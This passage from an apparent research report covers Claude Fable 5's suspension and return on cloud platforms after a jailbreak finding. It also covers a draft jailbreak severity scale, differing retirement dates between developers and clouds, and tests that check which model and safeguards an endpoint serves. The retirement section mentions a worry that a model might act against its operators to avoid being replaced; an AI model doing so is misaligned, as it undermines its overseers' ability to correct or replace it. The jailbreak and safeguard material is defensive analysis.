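AWS restored Fable 5 very quickly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that the model answered a test request at 15:50 Japan time on 1 July (23:50 on 30 June in California). The request went through Bedrock's US inference profile, a model name that lets AWS spread requests over several American regions. Anthropic didn't publish the hour when it restored the model in its own products, so Fable 5 may have returned to Bedrock at about the same time or even earlier.

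Other ways of calling the model on Bedrock failed in the same test:

| Way of reaching Fable 5 on Bedrock | Called from | Result on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| US profile | Northern Virginia | Answered in about 2.5 seconds |
| Global profile | Northern Virginia | Internal server error on three attempts |
| Global profile | Tokyo | Error about the data retention setting |
| Mantle, Bedrock's second endpoint for Claude | Five regions | "Not found" error in each |

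The Tokyo error may have been unrelated to the suspension. Fable 5 requires customers to accept data retention, and according to the error message, the "default" setting was not available for this model. Classmethod hadn't tested the Mantle endpoint before the suspension, so the failures there don't show that AWS had yet to restore it.

Bedrock listed the model as active in five regions, up from two in Classmethod's test of 10 June. Tokyo was one of the five, yet every call the tester made there failed. An "active" label is therefore poor evidence that customers in a particular region can use a model. The failed calls may also help explain why Info-Tech Research Group wrote that AWS was still working to get Fable 5 back onto Bedrock that week, since AWS may have restored only part of the service.

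The successful call shows even less about safety. The tester sent a greeting and asked the model to confirm its name. The model answered that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and didn't mention Fable 5. No cyber classifier should block a greeting, so the call would have succeeded with the old classifier, the new one or none. Classmethod's article lists the new classifier among the changes on Bedrock, but Classmethod took this from Anthropic's announcement and didn't test it.

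Amazon later confirmed in an undated post that Fable 5 was available again on Bedrock and on the Anthropic-operated Claude Platform on AWS. The post doesn't mention the classifier.

AWS most likely had the new classifier, or an equivalent, in place when it restored the model. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, and serving Fable 5 without the fix would have put the agreement with the government at risk. But this is an inference from the companies' incentives. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published the date AWS installed the classifier on Bedrock, and customers couldn't have determined it from the return of the service.

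Even the date of Fable 5's return to Google Cloud and Foundry is uncertain. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports only that access on all three clouds resumed soon after 1 July. Google Cloud's release notes feed, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), has no entry for the return between then and mid-August, although it records the arrival of two other Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June, according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026), so it was promoting Claude to businesses while its newest Claude model was still suspended. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced on 1 July that Fable 5 was back in Copilot, in a post reproduced by traeai (2026). The Copilot date doesn't establish when Foundry customers could call the model.

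| Service | Suspension | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own products | Notice at 00:50 UTC on 13 June | 1 July |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at 01:26 UTC on 13 June | At least partly by 06:50 UTC on 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Google Cloud | Almost certainly 12 or 13 June | Soon after 1 July, exact date unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Almost certainly 12 or 13 June | Soon after 1 July, exact date unclear |

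Claude should have been simpler to repair on Foundry than on the other two clouds, because Anthropic operates it there. Without published dates, nobody outside the companies can tell whether this made the repair faster.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble in June on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. When it brought Fable 5 back, it proposed a way to do this that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

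Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. A jailbreak that speeds up experts scores higher than one that helps only beginners.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
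- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

The scores add up to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the result, but they can raise it, for example if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

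Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have received a high rating. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

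If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon finding would probably be a CJS-0 as well. The draft therefore supports Anthropic's side of the June dispute, which gives governments a reason to examine it carefully before adopting it. Assessors would also have to decide whether to score only the results in a report or everything the technique might achieve, a choice that could have decided the outcome in June.

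Another drawback of measuring against existing tools is that the same jailbreak will score lower as rival models get better at hacking, even if the harm an attacker could do with it stays the same. The lower score is sensible for deciding which company should fix its model first, because blocking one of ten equally capable models doesn't stop an attacker, but it is less useful for a government worried about all ten.

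Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also said it was setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and it launched a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

In November 2026, Anthropic still called the framework an early draft on its page, and the partners don't appear to have published a later version. The draft sets no deadline for installing a fix on a partner's cloud and doesn't specify who would decide if a developer and a government disagreed about a score. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to write it, so they could add a deadline for their own clouds.

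## Retirement dates that differ between developer and cloud

Anthropic and AWS withdrew Claude Fable 5 within hours, but customers learn most models' retirement dates well in advance. The developer and the cloud often choose different dates. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3 on its own API on 21 July 2025, but AWS scheduled the last Bedrock copies to run until November 2026. A customer who read only Anthropic's list would have thought the model was unavailable more than a year before its scheduled end on Bedrock.

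### Notice periods

Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually one year after release. In retirement announcements made in 2025, it gave 181 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 3 and 189 days for Claude Opus 3, but every retirement it announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice.

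OpenAI promises more notice, with at least six months for generally available models and at least three for image generators and specialised variants (such as the Codex coding models). Preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can shorten all of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. In a mid-2026 edition of *Deprecations*, it promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it has since removed that sentence.

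On Azure, Microsoft sets a generally available model's retirement date on the day the model launches, normally 18 months ahead, so companies can plan for the retirement as soon as they start using the model.

The 18-month period is no longer reliable, though. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-5.1 as retiring in May 2027, 18 months after launch, but listed GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as retiring after only 12. GPT-5.2 was due to retire on 12 December 2026, five months before the older GPT-5.1, so customers who had upgraded to it would have had to move again sooner than those who had not. Microsoft's policy allows 12-month lifecycles where a model's provider defines one.

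Bedrock's retirement rules depend on when a model launched. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS promises at least 12 months on Bedrock, ending with a notice period of at least six months in the Legacy state. For models launched since then, AWS sets the notice period at either six months or 45 days and lists it on the model's card, along with an earliest end date if there is one. The newer policy has no general 12-month minimum, so customers have to read the card before they build on a model.

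Google doesn't state a general notice period for the Claude models it manages. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gives dates for each model, usually six months apart.

| Operator | Earliest end | Notice | New customers during the notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usually one year after release | At least 60 days | No stated restriction |
| OpenAI's API | None stated | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised and image models | No stated restriction |
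| Azure, generally available models | Set at launch, normally 18 months later | At least 60 days, by email | Closed from month 12 |
| Bedrock, launched before 7 September 2026 | 12 months after Bedrock launch | At least 6 months | Closed |
| Bedrock, launched since then | On the model card, if there is one | 6 months or 45 days | Closed |
| Google Cloud, Claude models | None stated | None stated, usually 6 months in practice | Closed |

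The companies also use the same words for different things. A Legacy model has a retirement date on Bedrock but may not have one yet on Azure, where Legacy only means that newer and more capable models exist. Azure also uses "Deprecated" in two ways. In its documentation, a Deprecated model still works for existing customers, but in data from its Models API, the term means that the model is no longer available. An insurer whose software checks the API field needs to know which meaning applies.

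Two companies gave less notice in October 2026 than their policies promise. One was OpenAI, which announced on 14 October that two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" models would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the six months it promises for generally available models. OpenAI didn't cite a safety or compliance reason on its list. A complaint on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice" looks justified under the published policy.

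AWS set even shorter deadlines for some old Claude models. In Mumbai, Singapore and several other regions, it put Claude Haiku 3 and Sonnet 3 into the Legacy state between 10 and 15 October 2026 and scheduled them to end on 13 or 27 November. This left customers 31 to 43 days instead of the promised six months. AWS doesn't explain the difference. It may have warned these customers earlier and then revised the dates, and Haiku 3 customers could have seen that AWS had begun retiring the model in most other regions in March. But a customer who relied on the written policy would have expected to keep the model until April 2027.

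### Claude's end dates on three routes

The table compares Anthropic's retirement dates with those on the two host-operated routes. A positive gap means the cloud copy outlasts Anthropic's. Google's dates are from June 2026. "Not listed" means the company's page had no date for the model, which may or may not have still been running.

| Model | Anthropic | Google-managed | Gap in days | Bedrock | Gap in days |
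|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | Not listed | – | 13 November 2026 in four regions, 27 November in Canada | +480, +494 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, both snapshots | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | +114 | 13 November 2026 in three Asian regions | +381 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 5 January 2026 | 1 August 2025 | −157 | Not listed | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2026 | 11 May 2026 | +81 | 13 November 2026 in Mumbai and London | +267 |
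| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 February 2026 | 5 July 2026 | +136 | Not listed | – |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 20 April 2026 | 23 August 2026 | +125 | 10 September 2026 in most regions, 27 November in Canada | +143, +221 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | Not listed | – | 14 October 2026 | +121 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Not listed | – | 8 January 2027 | +156 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Not listed | – | 8 April 2027 | +129 |

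The largest gaps apply only to the last few regions. AWS's current lists have no retirement date for Sonnet 3, 3.5 or 3.7 in the main US regions, where AWS may have retired them much earlier. For the three newest models, AWS set one date for all the regions it listed, and the gap is four to five months.

Most of that gap comes from the difference in notice periods:

retirement gap = host's delay in announcing + host's notice − developer's notice

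Anthropic announced the retirement of Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026. AWS moved the model into the Legacy state 33 days later and gave 184 days' notice, while Anthropic gave 61. The two retirement dates are therefore 156 days apart (33 + 184 − 61). For Sonnet 4, both companies gave notice on the same day, 14 April, but the Bedrock copy lasted 121 days longer because AWS's notice was three times as long.

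By the same calculation, AWS's 45-day notice period could reverse the usual order. If AWS and Anthropic announced a model's retirement on the same day, with 45 days' notice on Bedrock and 61 from Anthropic, the model would retire on Bedrock 16 days earlier, and customers couldn't use Bedrock to get extra time.

Google retired Claude Opus 3 five months before Anthropic removed it from its own API. On 30 June 2025, both companies marked the model for retirement, but Google allowed only 32 days before the shutdown. Google had offered Opus 3 in a single US region since May 2024, with low limits on requests per minute. Low demand or a shortage of chips might explain the early shutdown, but Google Cloud gives no reason.

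Claude's retirement dates on Foundry should match Anthropic's, because Anthropic operates the service there and its list covers Foundry. But in June 2026, Microsoft gave 19 October 2026 as the retirement date for both Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's date for Opus 4.1 was 75 days earlier, and its date for Sonnet 4.5 is 42 days later. Microsoft still classed Claude as a preview, and its dates for previews are provisional, so it may have corrected them since. Anthropic's list is the better guide. A customer who relied on Microsoft's schedule could have planned to use Opus 4.1 for two and a half months after requests to it began to fail.

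### OpenAI's end dates and Azure's

Cloud platforms often retire OpenAI's models before OpenAI does. Azure's dates vary by version and deployment type, so Azure can retire one deployment of a GPT-4o snapshot before OpenAI retires its own copy, and another deployment of the same snapshot after. The Azure dates below are from Microsoft's June 2026 schedule, except for the Azure Government date and the earlier retirement of two regional GPT-4o deployments.

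| Model | OpenAI's API | Azure deployment | Azure | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | Regional Standard | 31 March 2026 | −206 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | Other types | 1 October 2026 | −22 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | Regional Standard | 31 March 2026 | −289 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | Other types | 1 October 2026 | −105 |
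| GPT-4o, August 2024, fine-tuned | 14 January 2027 | Fine-tuned copies | 1 October 2027 | +260 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 14 January 2027 | All types | 1 October 2026 | −105 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Commercial cloud | 14 October 2026 | −92 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 | Azure Government | 14 October 2027 | +273 |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | Commercial cloud | 6 February 2027 | +57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 | Commercial cloud | 15 May 2027 | +44 |
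| GPT-5.1-Codex | 23 July 2026 | Commercial cloud | 15 May 2027 | +296 |

Microsoft's fixed 18-month lifecycle accounts for much of this pattern. GPT-4.1 came out on 14 April 2025, so its time on Azure ended on 14 October 2026. OpenAI sets its own retirement dates later. It kept GPT-4.1 available for 21 months but is retiring GPT-5 after only 16, so GPT-5 will be available longer on Azure.

Azure was due to retire its last ordinary GPT-4o deployments 13 days before OpenAI announced the end of the August and November snapshots. A customer watching only OpenAI's list would not have seen a retirement date for either version until after Azure's date had passed. In November 2026, a developer asked on OpenAI's community forum whether GPT-5-mini had different retirement dates on OpenAI and Azure. Going by Microsoft's June schedule, it did, and Azure would retire the model 57 days after OpenAI.

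Government customers can keep some models much longer than commercial customers. Microsoft plans to run GPT-4.1 in Azure Government until October 2027, a year after it retires the model on the commercial cloud. It also names GPT-4.1 as the government replacement for GPT-4o, which retires in both clouds on 1 October 2026, two weeks before GPT-4.1 retires on the commercial cloud.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement policies differ most clearly for fine-tuned copies. OpenAI shuts them down together with the base model, while Microsoft lets them run for another year. Microsoft advertises the difference. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. These customers have paid to train a copy and would have to pay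 again to train its successor, so the extra year is valuable to them and helps Microsoft keep their business.

### Capacity, private deals and extended access

Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and cloud hosts have the same reason to retire them early. There are also several reasons to keep them available longer.

A minimum-availability promise can delay retirement if a model reaches a cloud late. Bedrock's 12 months run from the model's launch on Bedrock, not from its first release. If AWS adds a model eight months after its developer releases it, the model must stay on Bedrock until at least 20 months after that release. The minimum made no difference to the Claude gaps in 2026, because AWS announced those retirements late enough for the notice period to run well past the 12 months. AWS's *Claude Sonnet 5* card lists a launch date of 30 June 2026, an end date no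 earlier than 30 June 2027 and a notice period of at least six months.

A replacement model may not be available in the region where a customer needs it. Ammann (2026) asked Microsoft about a regional GPT-4o deployment in Switzerland North that his company used in production. He could find no replacement with the same region and deployment type, and asked whether he would have to move to global processing or reserved capacity. If Microsoft retired GPT-4o there before a successor arrived, his company would have to send its data elsewhere or stop using the service. AWS may have kept Sonnet 3 in Mumbai, London, Singapore, São Paulo and Canada to spare customers the same choice, but it doesn't give a reason.

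Some customers can keep using a model after its published retirement date. AWS allows this if the customer has a private arrangement with the model provider, and OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Neither company publishes who has such a deal or how long it lasts. The dates in the tables therefore mark the end of public access, and a few copies may still be running later. Microsoft refuses all extensions for Azure customers.

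On Bedrock, the notice period for older models with end dates after 1 February 2026 has two parts. The price stays the same during the first, which lasts at least three months. During the second, called extended access, active customers can keep using the model for at least three more months, but its provider may charge more. For Claude models, AWS sets the end date and Anthropic sets the price during extended access.

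Extended access doubled the price of the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshot. AWS's pricing page, *Amazon Bedrock*, lists extended access to both snapshots at $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens since 1 December 2025. AWS's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (Amazon Bedrock Edition)* lists the later snapshot's ordinary price as $3 and $15. An insurer that sent 100 million tokens a month and received 20 million would have paid $1,200 a month instead of $600. It could have avoided the increase by using batch processing, in which AWS returns the answers later at half price, but a claims assistant has to reply while the policyholder is waiting.

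The higher price of extended access gives customers a reason to leave before the last day. That incentive is weaker for a company that has invested heavily in one version, because a few hundred dollars a month may be cheaper than retesting a product. The extended-access table on AWS's pricing page lists only the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet snapshots, although Opus 4.1 entered the same phase on 8 October 2026. AWS's policy for models launched since September 2026 doesn't mention extended access, so newer models may not get it.

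### Safety on a late-retired copy

The risk of using a model grows gradually after its developer retires it, as people keep finding jailbreaks for the old weights. A customer who stayed with Opus 4.1 on Bedrock until the last day would have missed any improvements in newer models' training for another 156 days.

A new classifier could reduce that risk, but Anthropic says Legacy models get no more updates, and it is unclear whether that rules out new classifiers. A dated snapshot's weights never change, so "updates" could mean new snapshots in the same line, in which case old models might still get better classifiers. It could also mean changes to everything around the weights, including safeguards. OpenAI used almost the same definition in mid-2026 and didn't clarify this either.

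AWS describes an Active model on Bedrock as one that the provider "is actively working on", which implies that the provider's work on a Legacy model has slowed or stopped. This does not establish whether work on classifiers is affected, but customers have reason to ask. AWS's own abuse detection is a separate service, and nothing in either lifecycle policy suggests that AWS turns it off for older models.

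Anthropic also has less reason to maintain protection for a model it no longer serves. If someone found a new jailbreak for Opus 4.1 in December 2026, Anthropic would build a fix only for its partners' customers. The work might be small if the jailbreak also affected newer models and a classifier that reads only text could block it on all of them. A linear probe would be harder to reuse because it reads the internal activity of one model.

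The clouds limit the exposure by closing old models to new customers. Someone who reads about a jailbreak for a Legacy model can't open a new Bedrock account to try it. Bedrock's 15-day inactivity rule can also shut out forgotten accounts that an intruder might use. These rules probably prevent more misuse than the price of extended access does, since an attacker could still buy 10 million input tokens for $60. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states a similar restriction for its own API, so a new customer there may be able to start using a model that is weeks from shutdown.

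In some regions, AWS was late to close models to new customers. Its list says Sonnet 3 became Legacy in Mumbai on 10 October 2026. If AWS treated the model as Active there until then, new customers could have started using it up to 446 days after Anthropic retired it. The risk was probably small, because Sonnet 3 dates from early 2024 and anyone can now download more capable models. Late closure of a recent model, such as Opus 4.1, deserves more attention.

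Old models raise concerns besides misuse. Willison quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency in its users. According to Fortune (2026), the later GPT-5.2 had additional guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kinds of relationship some people had formed with GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left the API unchanged.

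Two GPT-4o snapshots were therefore due to stay on OpenAI's API for 335 days after the model left ChatGPT. A company selling a chat companion could keep using one of them, but it would have to provide its own protections for vulnerable users, because the old weights wouldn't include any that OpenAI had built into GPT-5.2 or the ChatGPT app. The API snapshots may have differed from the model in ChatGPT, so they may not have had the same faults to the same degree.

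The companies' lifecycle pages and these accounts of GPT-4o contain no reports of harm from a copy that a cloud kept running after its developer had retired it. OpenAI's admission concerns a model that was still in normal service. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because people who got harmful advice from a companion app, or lost money to an AI-written scam, would rarely know which snapshot produced the text or who hosted it. For now, the case against late retirement is based on how old weights and new jailbreaks interact.

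### What retirement costs

Retiring every copy on the developer's date would also cause harm. Anthropic lists three kinds: people who value a particular model have to switch to another, researchers can no longer use it for continuing or comparative studies, and retirement creates risks to safety and to the model's welfare.

Moving off a retired model can involve more than rewriting software. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred the older model's conversational style. In January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice of the final withdrawal. About 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune calculated could mean 100,000 people. One of them wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel the words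 "I love you", though other models could say them.

The users most upset by losing the old model may include those whom OpenAI's newer guardrails were meant to protect. Willison agreed that ChatGPT should be more careful with personal decisions, but pointed out that suddenly losing its advice on them could be painful for someone who had come to depend on it. A longer notice period would give such users time to adjust, but they would spend that time using the model that had the problem.

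Developers describe more practical losses on OpenAI's community forum. In thread titles, they plead for GPT-4.1 to be kept until there is "a genuine behavioral replacement" and warn that losing an image model could spoil the look of a game. Another developer wanted to keep two speech models because users had grown used to their voices. A replacement may score higher on every test and still be unsuitable for a product that depended on the old model's style.

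Model retirement can prevent researchers from checking earlier work. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare two GPT-4 snapshots because both were available at the same time. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs from a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, presumably because they could no longer use the model itself. Later retirement dates on cloud platforms help a little. A team already using Sonnet 4 on Bedrock had four extra months to finish a study after Anthropic retired the model. But the platforms don't let new customers use a model during its notice period, which excludes researchers starting a study when comparing the old model with its replacement is most useful.

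The third downside of retirement that Anthropic lists, harm to model welfare, is the most speculative. An AI system might have interests of its own that retirement could harm, but there is no agreement on whether current models have any. Anthropic also lists a safety risk without explaining it. Some safety researchers worry that a model might act against its operators to avoid being replaced.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Researchers might then be able to repeat old experiments, but this doesn't help those who need access now. If Anthropic makes an old model available again, it will have to choose between the model's original safeguards and newer ones. Newer classifiers would make the model safer to offer but could change which questions it answers, so researchers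 would need to know which safeguards were running before comparing new results with earlier ones.

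## Checking which version and safeguards a hosted copy runs

After a jailbreak becomes public, the insurer with the claims assistant may want to know which snapshot answers its requests and whether the developer's newest classifier screens them. It can look up some of the information about the snapshot, but to find out about the classifier it has to trust the companies' announcements or run its own tests.

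### What the platforms disclose

Azure customers can query Microsoft's Models API for a model's lifecycle status, the dates when its use and fine-tuning end, and a separate end date for each deployment type. For Bedrock, AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* lists five fields: the model's status and the times when it launched, became Legacy, entered extended access and reached end of life. Only the status is required, so the dates may be missing. Neither the AWS list nor the key fields that Microsoft describes cover safeguards.

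The model name in a response often gives no more information than the name in the request. *HarvestBench* (2026), a study of whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals, ran its Claude-only experiments on Bedrock. It found that a request for claude-sonnet-5, one of Anthropic's undated names, returned the same name with no build number, so a customer can't tell from the response whether the name refers to one fixed snapshot.

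Some model names refer to different versions over time. According to *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), the "opus" setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, selects whichever Opus version is current that day. Two researchers who use it a week apart may therefore test different models and report them under the same name.

Model cards and status pages add little about safeguards. Amazon's post on the return of Claude Fable 5, for example, didn't mention the new classifier. None of the three clouds appears to publish version numbers or a change log for safety classifiers. Developers announce some updates, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology classifier in August, but customers can't find out from the platform which classifier screened a particular request.

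One reason to keep version numbers private is that attackers could use them to find hosted copies that still lack a fix. That is a good argument against a public list, but a weaker one against telling existing customers, who could add their own filter until the fix arrived.

### One snapshot on different servers

Even a customer who knows the snapshot can't be sure how a copy will behave. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints serving gpt-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's open models. Their scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. The gap came mainly from "Turbo" versions that used quantization, which runs the model faster by using less precise numbers.

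*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) defines a hosted model by its checkpoint and seven other features, including the provider, the context limit and the time of measurement. It mentions safety wrappers as one way hosts differ, but its formal definition does not list them separately.

Anthropic's models behaved differently across platforms in August and September 2025. The company ran Claude on three kinds of chip and aimed for the same quality everywhere. Anthropic's postmortem describes three overlapping faults in the serving systems.

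| Fault | Anthropic's API | Bedrock | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers, from 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak | Under 0.0004% of requests |
| Corrupted output, 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not given | None | None |
| Faulty token selection, from late August | Haiku 3.5, possibly also Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not given | None | None |

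The first fault, the Sonnet 4 routing error, grew much worse on 29 August after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, and it reached its 16% peak two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably have the next one sent there too.

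The second fault was a configuration error on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have Thai characters in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the configuration change on 2 September.

The third fault was harder to find because an earlier workaround had hidden it. When Claude writes, the serving software picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. On TPUs, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second error in a shortcut for finding the most probable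 tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the fault there.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open the investigation that found the faults until late that month. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults also caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. It has since promised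 more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems.

The first fault's peak rate on Bedrock was about a ninetieth of the rate for Anthropic's direct customers, but the complete repair reached Bedrock slightly later, by 18 September. Pinning Sonnet 4 did not protect customers, because the weights did not cause the problem. Anthropic needed weeks to find the cause even with full access to its own servers, and an outsider can examine only the model's answers.

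### Comparing two endpoints

To compare two endpoints, a tester has to check whether the overall pattern differs across many answers, rather than match single answers, because a model's answers to the same request can vary. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even with temperature, its randomness setting, at zero.

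Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. It starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to disprove. Here the assumption is that for the chosen prompts, both endpoints give every possible answer with the same probability. The test then works as follows:

1. Collect answers from both endpoints. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia, and about ten answers per prompt, or 250 answers from each endpoint.
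2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. This count measures how similar the two answers are.
3. Calculate the difference between the endpoints, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

4. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, reject the null hypothesis.

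Suppose two answers from the same endpoint match at 12 positions on average, but an answer from A and one from B match at only nine. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the endpoints were identical, it would be close to zero.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of attempts. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were about programming and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It might therefore detect a new snapshot with extra safety training even if the prompts are unrelated to safety.

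In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models at nine companies, spending less than a dollar on each audit. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at two levels of precision and flagged the 11 that differed from both. Azure's endpoints passed every test, but for three of the four models, Bedrock's failed at least one test.

The results, now more than two years old, show that a large cloud's copy of a model can differ measurably from the published weights without customers being told why. A failed test does not show that Amazon served a worse model, because the test can't distinguish between different numerical precision, a fault in the serving software and an extra instruction, any of which could have changed the answers.

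Claude and GPT models have no published weights that an outsider could use as a reference. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest using the developer's official API instead. The insurer could compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's API, but a match would show only that the two copies behave alike, and both might still lack a fix.

Hidden system prompts cause false alarms in this kind of comparison. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to unchanged models, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 67% of them as different models, and another text-based test wrongly flagged 53%. They proposed a test that offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, asks it to schedule a meeting, and records which tool it chooses. Models have stable preferences among tools, and a system prompt changes these less than it changes wording. This test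 distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and wrongly flagged 7% of the models with added prompts. This tolerance is a drawback when checking safeguards, because the test is designed to ignore system prompt changes, including added safety instructions.

### Substituted models

Much of this research is about fraud. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a host that advertises one model but runs another, such as a smaller one from the same family, whether intentionally or not. *KBF* (2026) found signs of this on unofficial resale platforms. It flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Unlike these platforms, AWS, Microsoft and Google have contracts with the developers, and they have far more to lose from cheating.

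Parikh identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Different models often give the same answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. In October 2026, Parikh spent $7.20 checking 96 endpoints of open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Of the endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model.

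One of the four exceptions was almost certainly a different company's model. The endpoint was supposed to serve Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4, and it twice identified itself as Gemma 4. The token counts on its bills also matched. Models divide text into tokens differently, and the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens on three messages, the same as Gemma 4 did elsewhere. Llama 4 Maverick would have used 15, 40 and 21. The host insisted that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. The endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter within a week of Parikh's report to the host.

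In another exception, requests to Mistral's own API for Mistral Small 3.2 returned answers closer to those of a later Mistral Small release in two of three runs. Parikh could not tell whether Mistral was serving the newer release under the older name or the correct weights with hidden text added before each message.

Token counts can also reveal hidden instructions. A one-line question to Grok 4.7 was billed as 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so someone had added a long text before the question. Because the requests went through OpenRouter, Parikh couldn't tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it. A normal bill doesn't rule out hidden text, since five models gave the current date even though the bill didn't include the tokens needed to supply it.

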